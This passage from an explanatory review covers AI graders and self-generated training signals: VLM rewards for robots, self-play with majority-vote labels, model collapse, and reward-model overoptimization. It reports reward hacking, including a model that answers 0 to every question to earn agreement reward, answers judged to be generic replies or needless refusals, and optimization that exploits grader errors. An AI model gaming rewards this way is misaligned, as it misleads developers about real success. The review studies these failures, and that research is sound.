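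|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

With the original instruction for the nut and peg, the grader accepted clips of unfinished attempts more often than clips of finished ones, so it could reward a robot less for completing the task. The original instruction for the stick task never produced a reward. For the square nut, the new instruction removed a few false positives but also most of the correct rewards.

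The zeros in the last column are probably too optimistic, because the program chose each instruction using these same clips. The clips also come only from correct demonstrations, so they don't include other kinds of failure, such as putting the can in the wrong container.

The new instruction for the can requires it to be resting inside a compartment and the gripper to have let go. One of the stranger instructions calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the grader interprets the image. Another, for closing a box with its cover, checks whether the box is off the table with a green dot visible on top, but not whether it is closed. Robots trained with different instructions for this task reached similar success rates, so indirect visual cues can be good enough. But they may stop working if the scene changes, and the team warns that Demo2Reward could overfit to the few demonstrations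 it uses.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The team first compared Demo2Reward with the original instructions on the can and square-nut tasks. Robots trained with the original instructions struggled, especially with the can, and Demo2Reward's instructions led to higher success rates on both tasks. This suggests that the robot could learn the square-nut task even though the grader missed most of the clips that showed it completed.

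The team compared several sources of reward on four other tasks, with ten runs for each. The tasks were the nut and peg, closing a box, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, and pulling a box with a stick. Even when the simulator supplied the true outcome as the reward, success peaked at about 60–80%. Demo2Reward did better than every other VLM method, raising success by up to 40%, and came close to the true reward on the mug task.

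The original grader and GVL, in which a VLM estimates what percentage of the task is complete, had some success on some tasks. The other two methods achieved almost nothing: RoboCLIP, which measures how similar a video is to a demonstration, and the grader from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), which was fine-tuned on robot video.

GVL and RoboCLIP also used the demonstrations, so Demo2Reward's advantage didn't come only from having them. In a test on two of the tasks, showing the grader a demonstration each time it judged an attempt made the robot's results worse. The team suggests that the longer input makes attempts harder to judge.

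In the real-robot trial, an arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the robot trained with Demo2Reward had a success rate 20% higher than one trained with the original instruction. It did about as well as a robot rewarded by a hand-written check of the gripper's position. These results are averages over only three runs. The position check also measured something slightly different from the new instruction, which required the grader to reject a lid the gripper was still holding.

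Nobody has to grade attempts during training, but someone has to demonstrate the task beforehand, usually by operating the robot remotely, and label when the task is complete. The extra work is mainly the labelling, because robot developers often collect demonstrations anyway and the robots in these experiments also learned their movements from them. Scripted controllers supplied the demonstrations for the simulated tasks in the ten-run comparison.

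### Comparing an image with a sentence

VLM-RM, the CLIP-based method from *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, is simpler and needs no demonstrations. CLIP represents the image and the task description as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

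The researchers used descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid. One of them watched 100 attempts at each of eight tasks and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the right pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg.

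The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The reward also depended heavily on how the scene looked. The robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original graphics and 91% with more realistic textures. Of the four CLIP models the researchers tried on this task, only the largest worked.

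Similarity is also a poor measure of success in tasks where one word or the order of events matters. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ by one word but describe different actions. In one navigation game, their agent's score fell from 24.9 without a VLM to 12.4 with a similarity reward. It rose to 37.5 when they required a high similarity, gave the reward only once, and reduced it for instructions that the VLM marked as complete too often.

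### Learning from a VLM's preferences

Another approach is to ask a VLM which of two images from a robot's attempts shows more progress. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the VLM describes both images, then picks the better one or reports no difference. The method trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on these choices and updates it with new comparisons as the robot improves.

Comparisons help early in training because they can show which of two failures came closer to the goal. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth. It did better than CLIP similarity and asking the VLM to score each image. For the drawer, most of the VLM's direct scores were 0, so a reward model trained on them learned to give 0 to everything. On six tasks, the comparison method matched or beat training on preferences taken from the simulator's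 own reward.

The VLM's choices were less accurate when two images showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy, and sometimes fell as an expert got closer to finishing the task. Gemini-Pro judged folded cloth poorly, so the team used GPT-4V for that task. In three other tasks, they made the robot invisible in the images to keep the VLM's judgments focused on the object. This is easy in a simulator but requires image editing with a real camera. A later method, *Preference VLM* (2025), adds a limited number of human preferences to the VLM's.

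### Graders trained on robot video

Developers can also train the grader for the job. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. Most public robot videos show successful attempts, so the team had to make examples of failure. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short.

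On a test of 2,831 examples that people had checked, the larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.665 points, the lowest error among 22 models and slightly below GPT-5 mini's 0.691. Leaving out the made-up failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450.

The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
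|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's accuracy varies widely between robots and scenes. Its average error was 1.394 on videos of two arms handling towels. Gumbsch and colleagues tried three ways of using its ratings in their simulations, and none produced consistent success. They suggest that training on videos of real robots may not have prepared RoboReward for simulated ones.

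### Opening the wrong drawer

A grader can also teach a robot a mistake along with the right task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, with different rewards. Robometer is another grader trained on robot video.

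| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True outcome | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would think all three rewards had worked. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true outcome.

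The usual accuracy test can miss this too. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. In most failures the robot made little progress, which was easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best behaviour under a KL penalty:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the new frequencies must be rescaled to add up to 100%. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Training can therefore make wrong-drawer attempts more common even if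 the grader scores the right drawer higher, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above the failures that make up most of the robot's early attempts.

This suggests a test developers can run before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven the team made the prediction before training. Without a simulator, a person has to label the videos, but a few hundred is far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

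The team also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and Robometer grades the new images. Opening the upper drawer earns no reward, because the new images show that drawer in its original position. With this method, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9, about the same as when the reward was the true outcome. This works only if the robot trains in simulation, but the benefit carried over to the physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

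## Models that set, answer and grade their own exercises

In the robot experiments, people chose the tasks and a VLM judged the attempts. Some researchers let a model write the exercises, answer them and grade the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on mathematics this way, starting with no human-written problems or answers.

### How R-Zero works

The program makes two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The program trains them in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learns.

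The Challenger goes first. Its instructions ask for a new competition-style problem, and the Solver answers each problem ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, which the program treats as correct. The Challenger then receives a reward based on how divided the Solver was:

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label. If 5 of 10 answers match, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If 9 match, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and if all 10 match, it is 0. The reward is meant to produce problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, since GRPO gets no training signal from problems the Solver always gets right or always gets wrong.

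The program also subtracts a penalty for repetition. If a quarter of the problems in a batch are close variants of one another, each of those variants loses 0.25.

The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those for which 3 to 7 of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. After 15 training steps, a new round begins with the improved Solver.

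When the label is wrong, training rewards a wrong answer and penalizes the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the ten answers are six 12s, three 15s and one 20. The label is then 12, the most common answer. If the Solver writes three 12s and two 15s during training, GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 an advantage of −1.22, so the correct answer becomes less likely.

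Another weakness of the uncertainty reward is that a badly worded problem can split the Solver's answers just as a hard one can. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, criticizes the reward for measuring only how confused the Solver is. The 3-to-7 rule removes some of the bad problems. One model averaged 31.15 on tests of general reasoning when trained with the rule but 26.69 when trained without it, hardly better than its 26.34 before training.

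### Better scores from worse labels

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, over four rounds. The score is its average on seven mathematics tests with known answers, so the Solver's votes did not affect it. To estimate how many labels were correct, the team compared them with answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, from Gemini.

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini |
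|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid part of it. The labels got worse throughout because the Challenger's problems became harder and the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often. GPT-4o and Gemini can also be wrong, so the true percentages are uncertain, but results from both show this decline.

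R-Zero's gain is substantial. The same model scored 48.99 when trained on a set of mathematics problems with human labels, almost exactly what R-Zero achieved without human labels. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems gave a score of 51.34.

Surprisingly, the model reached its best score in a round when, according to Gemini, fewer than half the labels were right. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the eventual decline. They suspect that a model trained only on its own material loses variety or amplifies its own biases.

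Some of the improvement may not depend on the labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites research in which models improved with spurious rewards, or because they had already seen the test problems, and says it "remains unsettled" under what conditions training without labels works. A run with random labels would have helped show how much R-Zero's votes contributed. The Challenger's training mattered less for a larger model. An 8-billion-weight Solver improved from 48.64 to 52.10 with problems from an untrained Challenger, and to 53.72 with the full method.

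Using two copies seems to help. When one set of weights filled both roles, 63.4% of first-round labels were correct, compared with 71.0% with two copies, and the score began to fall in the second round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself, which would be related to self-preference.

### How agreement can rise while correctness falls

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied majority voting in a simpler setting, where people had written the problems but the model never saw the answers. At each step, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model answered 16 problems 32 times each. An answer scored 1 if it matched the majority for its problem and 0 if it didn't.

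At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. With each of the three problem sets the team used, the model's score on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting value. For two of the sets, that peak matched the best result from training on correct answers.

On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement among the model's answers jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. The score also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went beyond two passes through the data.

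Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can cause both the early gains and the collapse. Suppose a model answers 100 problems many times each. On 60 of them, the correct answer is the most common and makes up 60% of its answers. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common and the correct one makes up 20%. The model's accuracy is then 44%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has only become more consistent. Its answers now agree on all 100 problems, but it never gives the correct answer on the 40 where it was usually wrong.

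*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

A model can get the full reward more easily by giving the same answer to every problem than by becoming consistent on each problem separately. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model trained on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, again after working out the right answer. Both answers received the full reward because every other attempt also ended in 0. Once all the answers in a group agree, their advantages are 0, so the reward doesn't move the model back towards correct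 answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three other models also declined sharply under majority voting. With the paper's own method, which adds rephrased versions of each problem, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO was enough.
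- They took all the labels from the original model before training began. The results were about as good as with constantly updated labels, and training was much more stable.
- They used only the easiest third of DAPO. Even after three passes through these problems, the model had not collapsed, and it did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole set.

Developers can find the easiest problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model most consistently gives the same answer. Stopping training at the right time requires some correct answers, so it needs a little of the human labelling that the method was meant to avoid.

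These results help to explain R-Zero's behaviour. Its labels stay fixed within each round, so a Solver that suddenly answered 0 to everything would lose reward until the next round's vote. That should slow a collapse. But the Challenger keeps looking for problems on which the Solver's answers differ, while Shafayat and colleagues got more stable training from problems on which the model's answers mostly matched.

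### Questions about pictures

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted R-Zero to vision-language models. One copy of the model, the Questioner, writes a question about an image. A second copy, the Reasoner, receives both and answers several times. The majority answer becomes the label, and the Questioner's reward uses the same formula as that of R-Zero's Challenger. The images came from a collection of 47,000 that includes charts, textbook pages and medical scans. The collection also has questions and answers, which the team left out.

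The image gives the Questioner something to ask about and, for most questions, determines the right answer. But the reward depends only on how much the Reasoner's answers agree and on the variety and format of the questions, not on whether a question requires the image or whether the majority answer matches it.

The team trained three models and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows the plain average of the seven scores.

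| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

Some of the averages printed in the paper differ from these. For MiMo, the printed average rises from 43.56 to 45.69, but the actual average of the seven scores falls slightly. So only the two Qwen models improved, not all three as claimed.

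Even the Qwen gains may come partly from learning the answer format. Before training, the smaller model scored 19.95 on a test with four options per question and 32.81 on a yes/no test, both below chance, probably because it often failed to answer in a form that counted. After one round of training, its yes/no score rose to 91.80.

The comparison with human labels also depends heavily on that yes/no test. He and colleagues trained the same Qwen models on the human questions and answers for these images, and the overall averages were similar to VisPlay's. On the other six tests, the models trained on human labels averaged 43.7 and 48.0, compared with 41.9 and 42.9 for VisPlay. The gap was largest on MathVerse, a test of math problems with diagrams, where the larger model scored 53.2 with human labels and 39.1 with VisPlay.

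As in R-Zero, the labels became less reliable. Another model judged 72% of them correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third.

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) removed the image collection as well. It uses three copies of one VLM. The Proposer writes a description of a picture, an easy question with its answer, and a hard question without an answer. The Coder writes SVG code to draw the picture, and the Solver answers both questions. For example, the description might specify a bar chart with a blue bar of height 7, and the easy question might ask for the bar's height. If the Solver answers 7, the drawing probably matches the description.

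This partly checks the pictures, although the Coder could also pass the check by writing the answer in the drawing, as the image generators did with their labels. The label for the hard question is still the Solver's majority answer. An 8-billion-weight model's average on ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first round and to 53.1 in the second, so most of the gain again came early.

### Answers that ignore the image

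A vision-language model can often guess an answer from patterns in language. Asked "What colour is the banana?", it can answer "yellow" without using the picture. If the banana is green but seven of the model's ten answers are "yellow", the majority label is "yellow", and training discourages the three answers that were based on the picture.

Correct labels don't fully solve this problem. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, so a model that guesses "yellow" without looking at the picture will usually earn the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when only the final answer is rewarded, a correct guess with an invented justification earns the same reward as careful reasoning.

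One possible remedy is to reward grounded answers, meaning those whose claims the picture supports. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Both started from a reward that compared each answer's wording with that of a reference answer and ignored the image. A large vision-language model then judged what share of the trained model's answers were reward hacking, such as generic replies or needless refusals.

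The team's first test used questions about images that a model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons. They had a VLM list the objects and other details visible in each image, about 19 on average, and gave a bonus to answers that mentioned them. A model can earn this bonus by naming objects that have nothing to do with the question. The share of hacked answers rose at all four model sizes, for example from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest model. That is only about seven more of the 320 test answers, but a rise at every size is unlikely to be chance.

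In the second test, which used questions about charts, a large VLM read each answer during training and judged whether the image supported it. A supported answer gained 1 point, a partly supported one gained 0.25, and an unsupported one lost 1. The share of hacked answers fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that checking for visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but they tested the keyword list and the VLM judge on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The same VLM also judged grounding and counted the hacked answers at the end, so the small improvement could mean that the model had learned what this judge accepts.

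### Tasks and rewards in game worlds

Google DeepMind used a similar loop for SIMA 2, an agent that acts in three-dimensional worlds, which it announced in November 2025. SIMA 2 plays video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on the company's Gemini model and first learned from recordings of people playing.

Gemini proposes a task in a new game, SIMA 2 attempts it, and Gemini estimates a reward for the attempt. The attempt and its reward then become training data for the next version of the agent. According to the announcement, later versions succeeded at tasks that earlier ones had failed, without new human demonstrations. DeepMind also ran this loop in playable worlds generated by the model Genie 3.

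The announcement did not report how often Gemini rewarded failed attempts. This rate matters most for tasks the agent rarely completes, where false positives can outnumber correct rewards, as in the robot experiments. The announcement also didn't compare the loop with training on the game's own record of what happened, which would have shown how much Gemini's mistakes harmed training. Because Gemini chose the tasks as well as grading them, progress on those tasks is weak evidence of progress on tasks it never proposed.

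### Exercises that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model also writes and solves its own exercises, but they are about computer code. Some give a program and an input and ask for the output. Others ask for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits a set of examples. A computer can check every answer by running the code.

This removes the risk of accepting a wrong answer because the model gives it most often. A model that answered 0 to every exercise would usually be wrong, and it would get no reward for being consistent. The labels also stay accurate as the exercises get harder, whereas R-Zero's got steadily worse. Meta's programming experiment had already shown the value of running the code instead of relying on a language model's judgement.

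Accurate labels don't guarantee useful exercises, though. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two methods, R-Zero did better on mathematics for all four models, probably because its exercises were mathematics problems and Absolute Zero's were about code. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero scored 49.93 and Absolute Zero scored 46.42. Results on general reasoning were mixed, and one small model did clearly better with Absolute Zero, scoring 16.03 against 11.12 with R-Zero.

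A program that checks only the final answer can also accept lucky guesses and invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out. And many questions, including most questions about photographs, have no answer that a program can compute. But when code draws the picture, a program can get answers from the code. For example, if the code for a chart sets the blue bar's height to 7, a program can compare that number with the model's answer. MM-Zero has such code for every picture, but it still labels its hard questions by majority vote.

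## What repeated rounds of grading and retraining converge to

R-Zero's mathematics model improved most in its first round of training on its own problems and got worse in its fourth. Early gains that level off or reverse are common when a model keeps learning from its own graded outputs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains one version of this pattern mathematically. It shows that repeated filtering by the same grader pulls a model towards the grader's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the model can get close to the truth and then move away from it.

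### Model collapse without a grader

Their work responds to earlier warnings about training models on unfiltered generated data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written. Quality declined, which they called *model collapse*. Models first lose the rare content in the original data. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to that data and often have much less variety.

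The main cause is sampling, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a fair die. If you roll it ten times, get no 2, and reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. At least one number is missing from ten rolls of a fair die about 73% of the time, so repeating this process soon eliminates numbers. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a process must end with a single outcome. Errors also arise when a model is too simple to represent the data, or when training doesn't find the best weights.

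In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 34 after training on the real articles. Training later generations only on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), later research proposed the same simple remedy of adding generated data to the human data instead of replacing the human data.

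### What a biased grader adds

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it, so Yi and colleagues added a grader that accepts or rejects each example. In the simplest version of their problem, the model estimates an average. It makes a first estimate from some real measurements, then generates new measurements scattered around that estimate. The grader accepts only those within a certain range. The average of the accepted measurements becomes the new estimate, and the next round begins.

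The middle of the window is the grader's "knowledge center", and its distance from the truth is the grader's bias. The grader outputs only yes or no, not the center itself, but thousands of these outputs still carry information about where the center is.

This information can make up for a shortage of real data. Suppose the true average is 0, single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the model starts with 100 real measurements. Its expected squared error is 1/100, or 0.01. If the grader accepts values between −1 and 1, and the model retrains on 1,000 accepted values, the paper's formula gives an error of about 0.0011. The error falls because the window cuts off more high values than low ones when the model's estimate is too high, and more low values when it is too low. Filtering has reduced the variance, the part of the error due to chance in the original sample.

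If the grader's window runs from −0.95 to 1.05, its centre is off by 0.05. Filtering now adds some bias, but the error still falls, to about 0.0024. The same grader would make a model less accurate if that model was already accurate, such as one that started with 10,000 real measurements. Its initial error is only 0.0001, and retraining would raise it to at least about 0.0013, however many accepted values it used.

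### Where the rounds end

For repeated rounds, Yi and colleagues prove a limit of this form:

expected squared distance from the centre after k rounds ≤ ρ²ᵏ × initial squared distance + sampling noise

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks towards zero. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise disappears too, and the model converges to the grader's centre. A narrower window makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Without a grader, nothing pulls the model in any direction. More generated data can then keep the error from growing too large, but it can't bring the model closer to the truth.

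In an invented example, the truth is 1, the grader's centre is 1.3, and the model starts at 0. Each round moves the model halfway to the centre.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the grader's centre | Error (distance from the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.1375 | 0.1625 | 0.1375 |
| 4 | 1.219 | 0.081 | 0.219 |
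| Limit | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The error falls almost to zero in the second round and then grows towards 0.3. But the distance from the grader's centre halves each round, so a developer who relied on the grader would see steady progress and have no reason to stop. The developer would need an independent check to discover that the second round was the best. Even so, the final model is much better than the original.

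The decline depends on where the centre lies. If the centre were at 0.7, the model would approach it from below and never pass the truth, so the error would fall steadily to 0.3 and stay there. If the model had started at 1.1 with the centre at 1.3, every round would have increased its error.

The proof also requires the window to have both a lower and an upper limit. If the grader rejects only values that are too low, the estimates grow without bound. The reward for large image files was one-sided, and it led the generator to produce pure noise.

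### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images. In each round, the generator produced new digits, and a grader estimated how likely each one was to be real. The team kept the top 10% for each digit and retrained the generator on those. After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 21.17, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without a grader made the generator much worse.

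With 500 images and a grader, the generator came close to the result from 60,000 images. But the strongest grader had trained on all 60,000, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. Graders trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the generator levelled off early or got worse with the weakest ones.

A second measure, which estimates how well the generator accounts for real test images, including unusual ones, showed the predicted reversal. In separate runs of 50 rounds, this measure improved until about round 10 or 15 and then worsened, while FID kept improving. Lower scores are better, and the second measure ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The digits were becoming sharper, but the grader tended to reject kinds of digit that were harder to draw.

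The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote summaries and the program kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while a model retrained without filtering made no meaningful progress. This confirms that filtering can help. It doesn't test the warning about bias, because the grader compared the summaries with human-written ones and the final test used the same measure of shared words.

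### From regression to larger models

The theorem applies to linear regression, where the right answer is a fixed set of numbers and error is the distance from them. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single "true model" of this kind. A chatbot can become more accurate but less pleasant to read, and a single distance can't measure both changes.

Their regression model also can't lose variety, because it always scatters new examples by the same amount. Each round trains only on the latest accepted examples, whereas developers often mix in real data or use a KL penalty. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to predict where a large model will end up or after how many rounds it will start to decline. The direction of the pull probably does carry over, since it also appeared in the digit experiment, where the model doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

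### The best outcome under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the destination has an exact formula, which Luo and colleagues used in a simpler form to explain the robot that opened the wrong drawer:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training is meant to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. This objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the model and the distribution given by the formula. The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when the model matches the formula exactly, so the formula gives the optimum.

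When you compare two outputs, Z cancels. Their odds change by a factor of e^(difference in reward / β). If the grader overrates a flaw by 0.2 and β is 0.05, that factor is e⁴, or about 55. In this invented example, all outputs deserve the same grade, and 1% of the starting model's outputs have the flaw:

| β | Change in the flaw's odds | Share of outputs with the flaw after training |
|---|---|---|
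| 0.20 | × 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | × 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | × 55 | 36% |

A small, consistent grading error can thus turn a rare fault into a common one, as happened with oversaturated pictures and drawings with written labels. But an actual training run may stop well short of the optimum.

### How selection reduces variety

The formula also describes repeated selection without a penalty. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a model generates several candidates, a person or program picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^reward. With a very large number of candidates, t rounds give the same result as training with β = 1/t.

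An overrating of 0.2 multiplies a flaw's odds by only about 1.22 in one round of selection, which may look harmless. Over 20 rounds, this compounds to a factor of about 55.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward among those the original model could produce. All other outputs disappear, even those that score only slightly lower. Selection can therefore destroy variety even when the grader doesn't penalize it. Reaching this limit may take many rounds, though. A reward difference of 0.01 changes the odds between two outputs by about 10% in ten rounds, and by a factor of 22,000 only after 1,000 rounds. Over the few rounds that developers run, larger differences in reward matter much more.

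The team tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator came to produce almost only planes. In a more realistic test, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven over ten rounds, although the reward wasn't meant to favour any class.

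When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data in each round, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Real data therefore limits the loss of variety here, as it limits model collapse.

These results assume that the reward stays the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change in response to the model's outputs. The outputs may then become less varied while the preferences drift, so what the model converges to is no longer fixed in advance.

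### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

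The team used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

The gain is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(a − b log d), so the decline is more gradual.

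Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. At the same distance from the starting model, training with a KL penalty gave the same gold score as stopping early without one, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also explain why random errors alone wouldn't cause a fall in true quality. Suppose a grade is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally. Choosing outputs with higher grades then raises true quality by half as much as the grade, so progress is slower than it looks but continues. A fall requires an error that grows as the outputs become less familiar to the grader. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the grader's training data, so the grader learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces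 answers far longer than any in that data, past the point where extra length helps.

The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, similar in design to the models it trained. Any mistakes it shared with them would not have shown up as a fall in its scores.

Recent work adds a more precise account of how much data the grader needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable gain:

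gain grows roughly as √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. If K is much larger than log M, the model being trained can move further than the data justifies and begins to exploit the grader's mistakes. If K is much smaller, some of the data is wasted.

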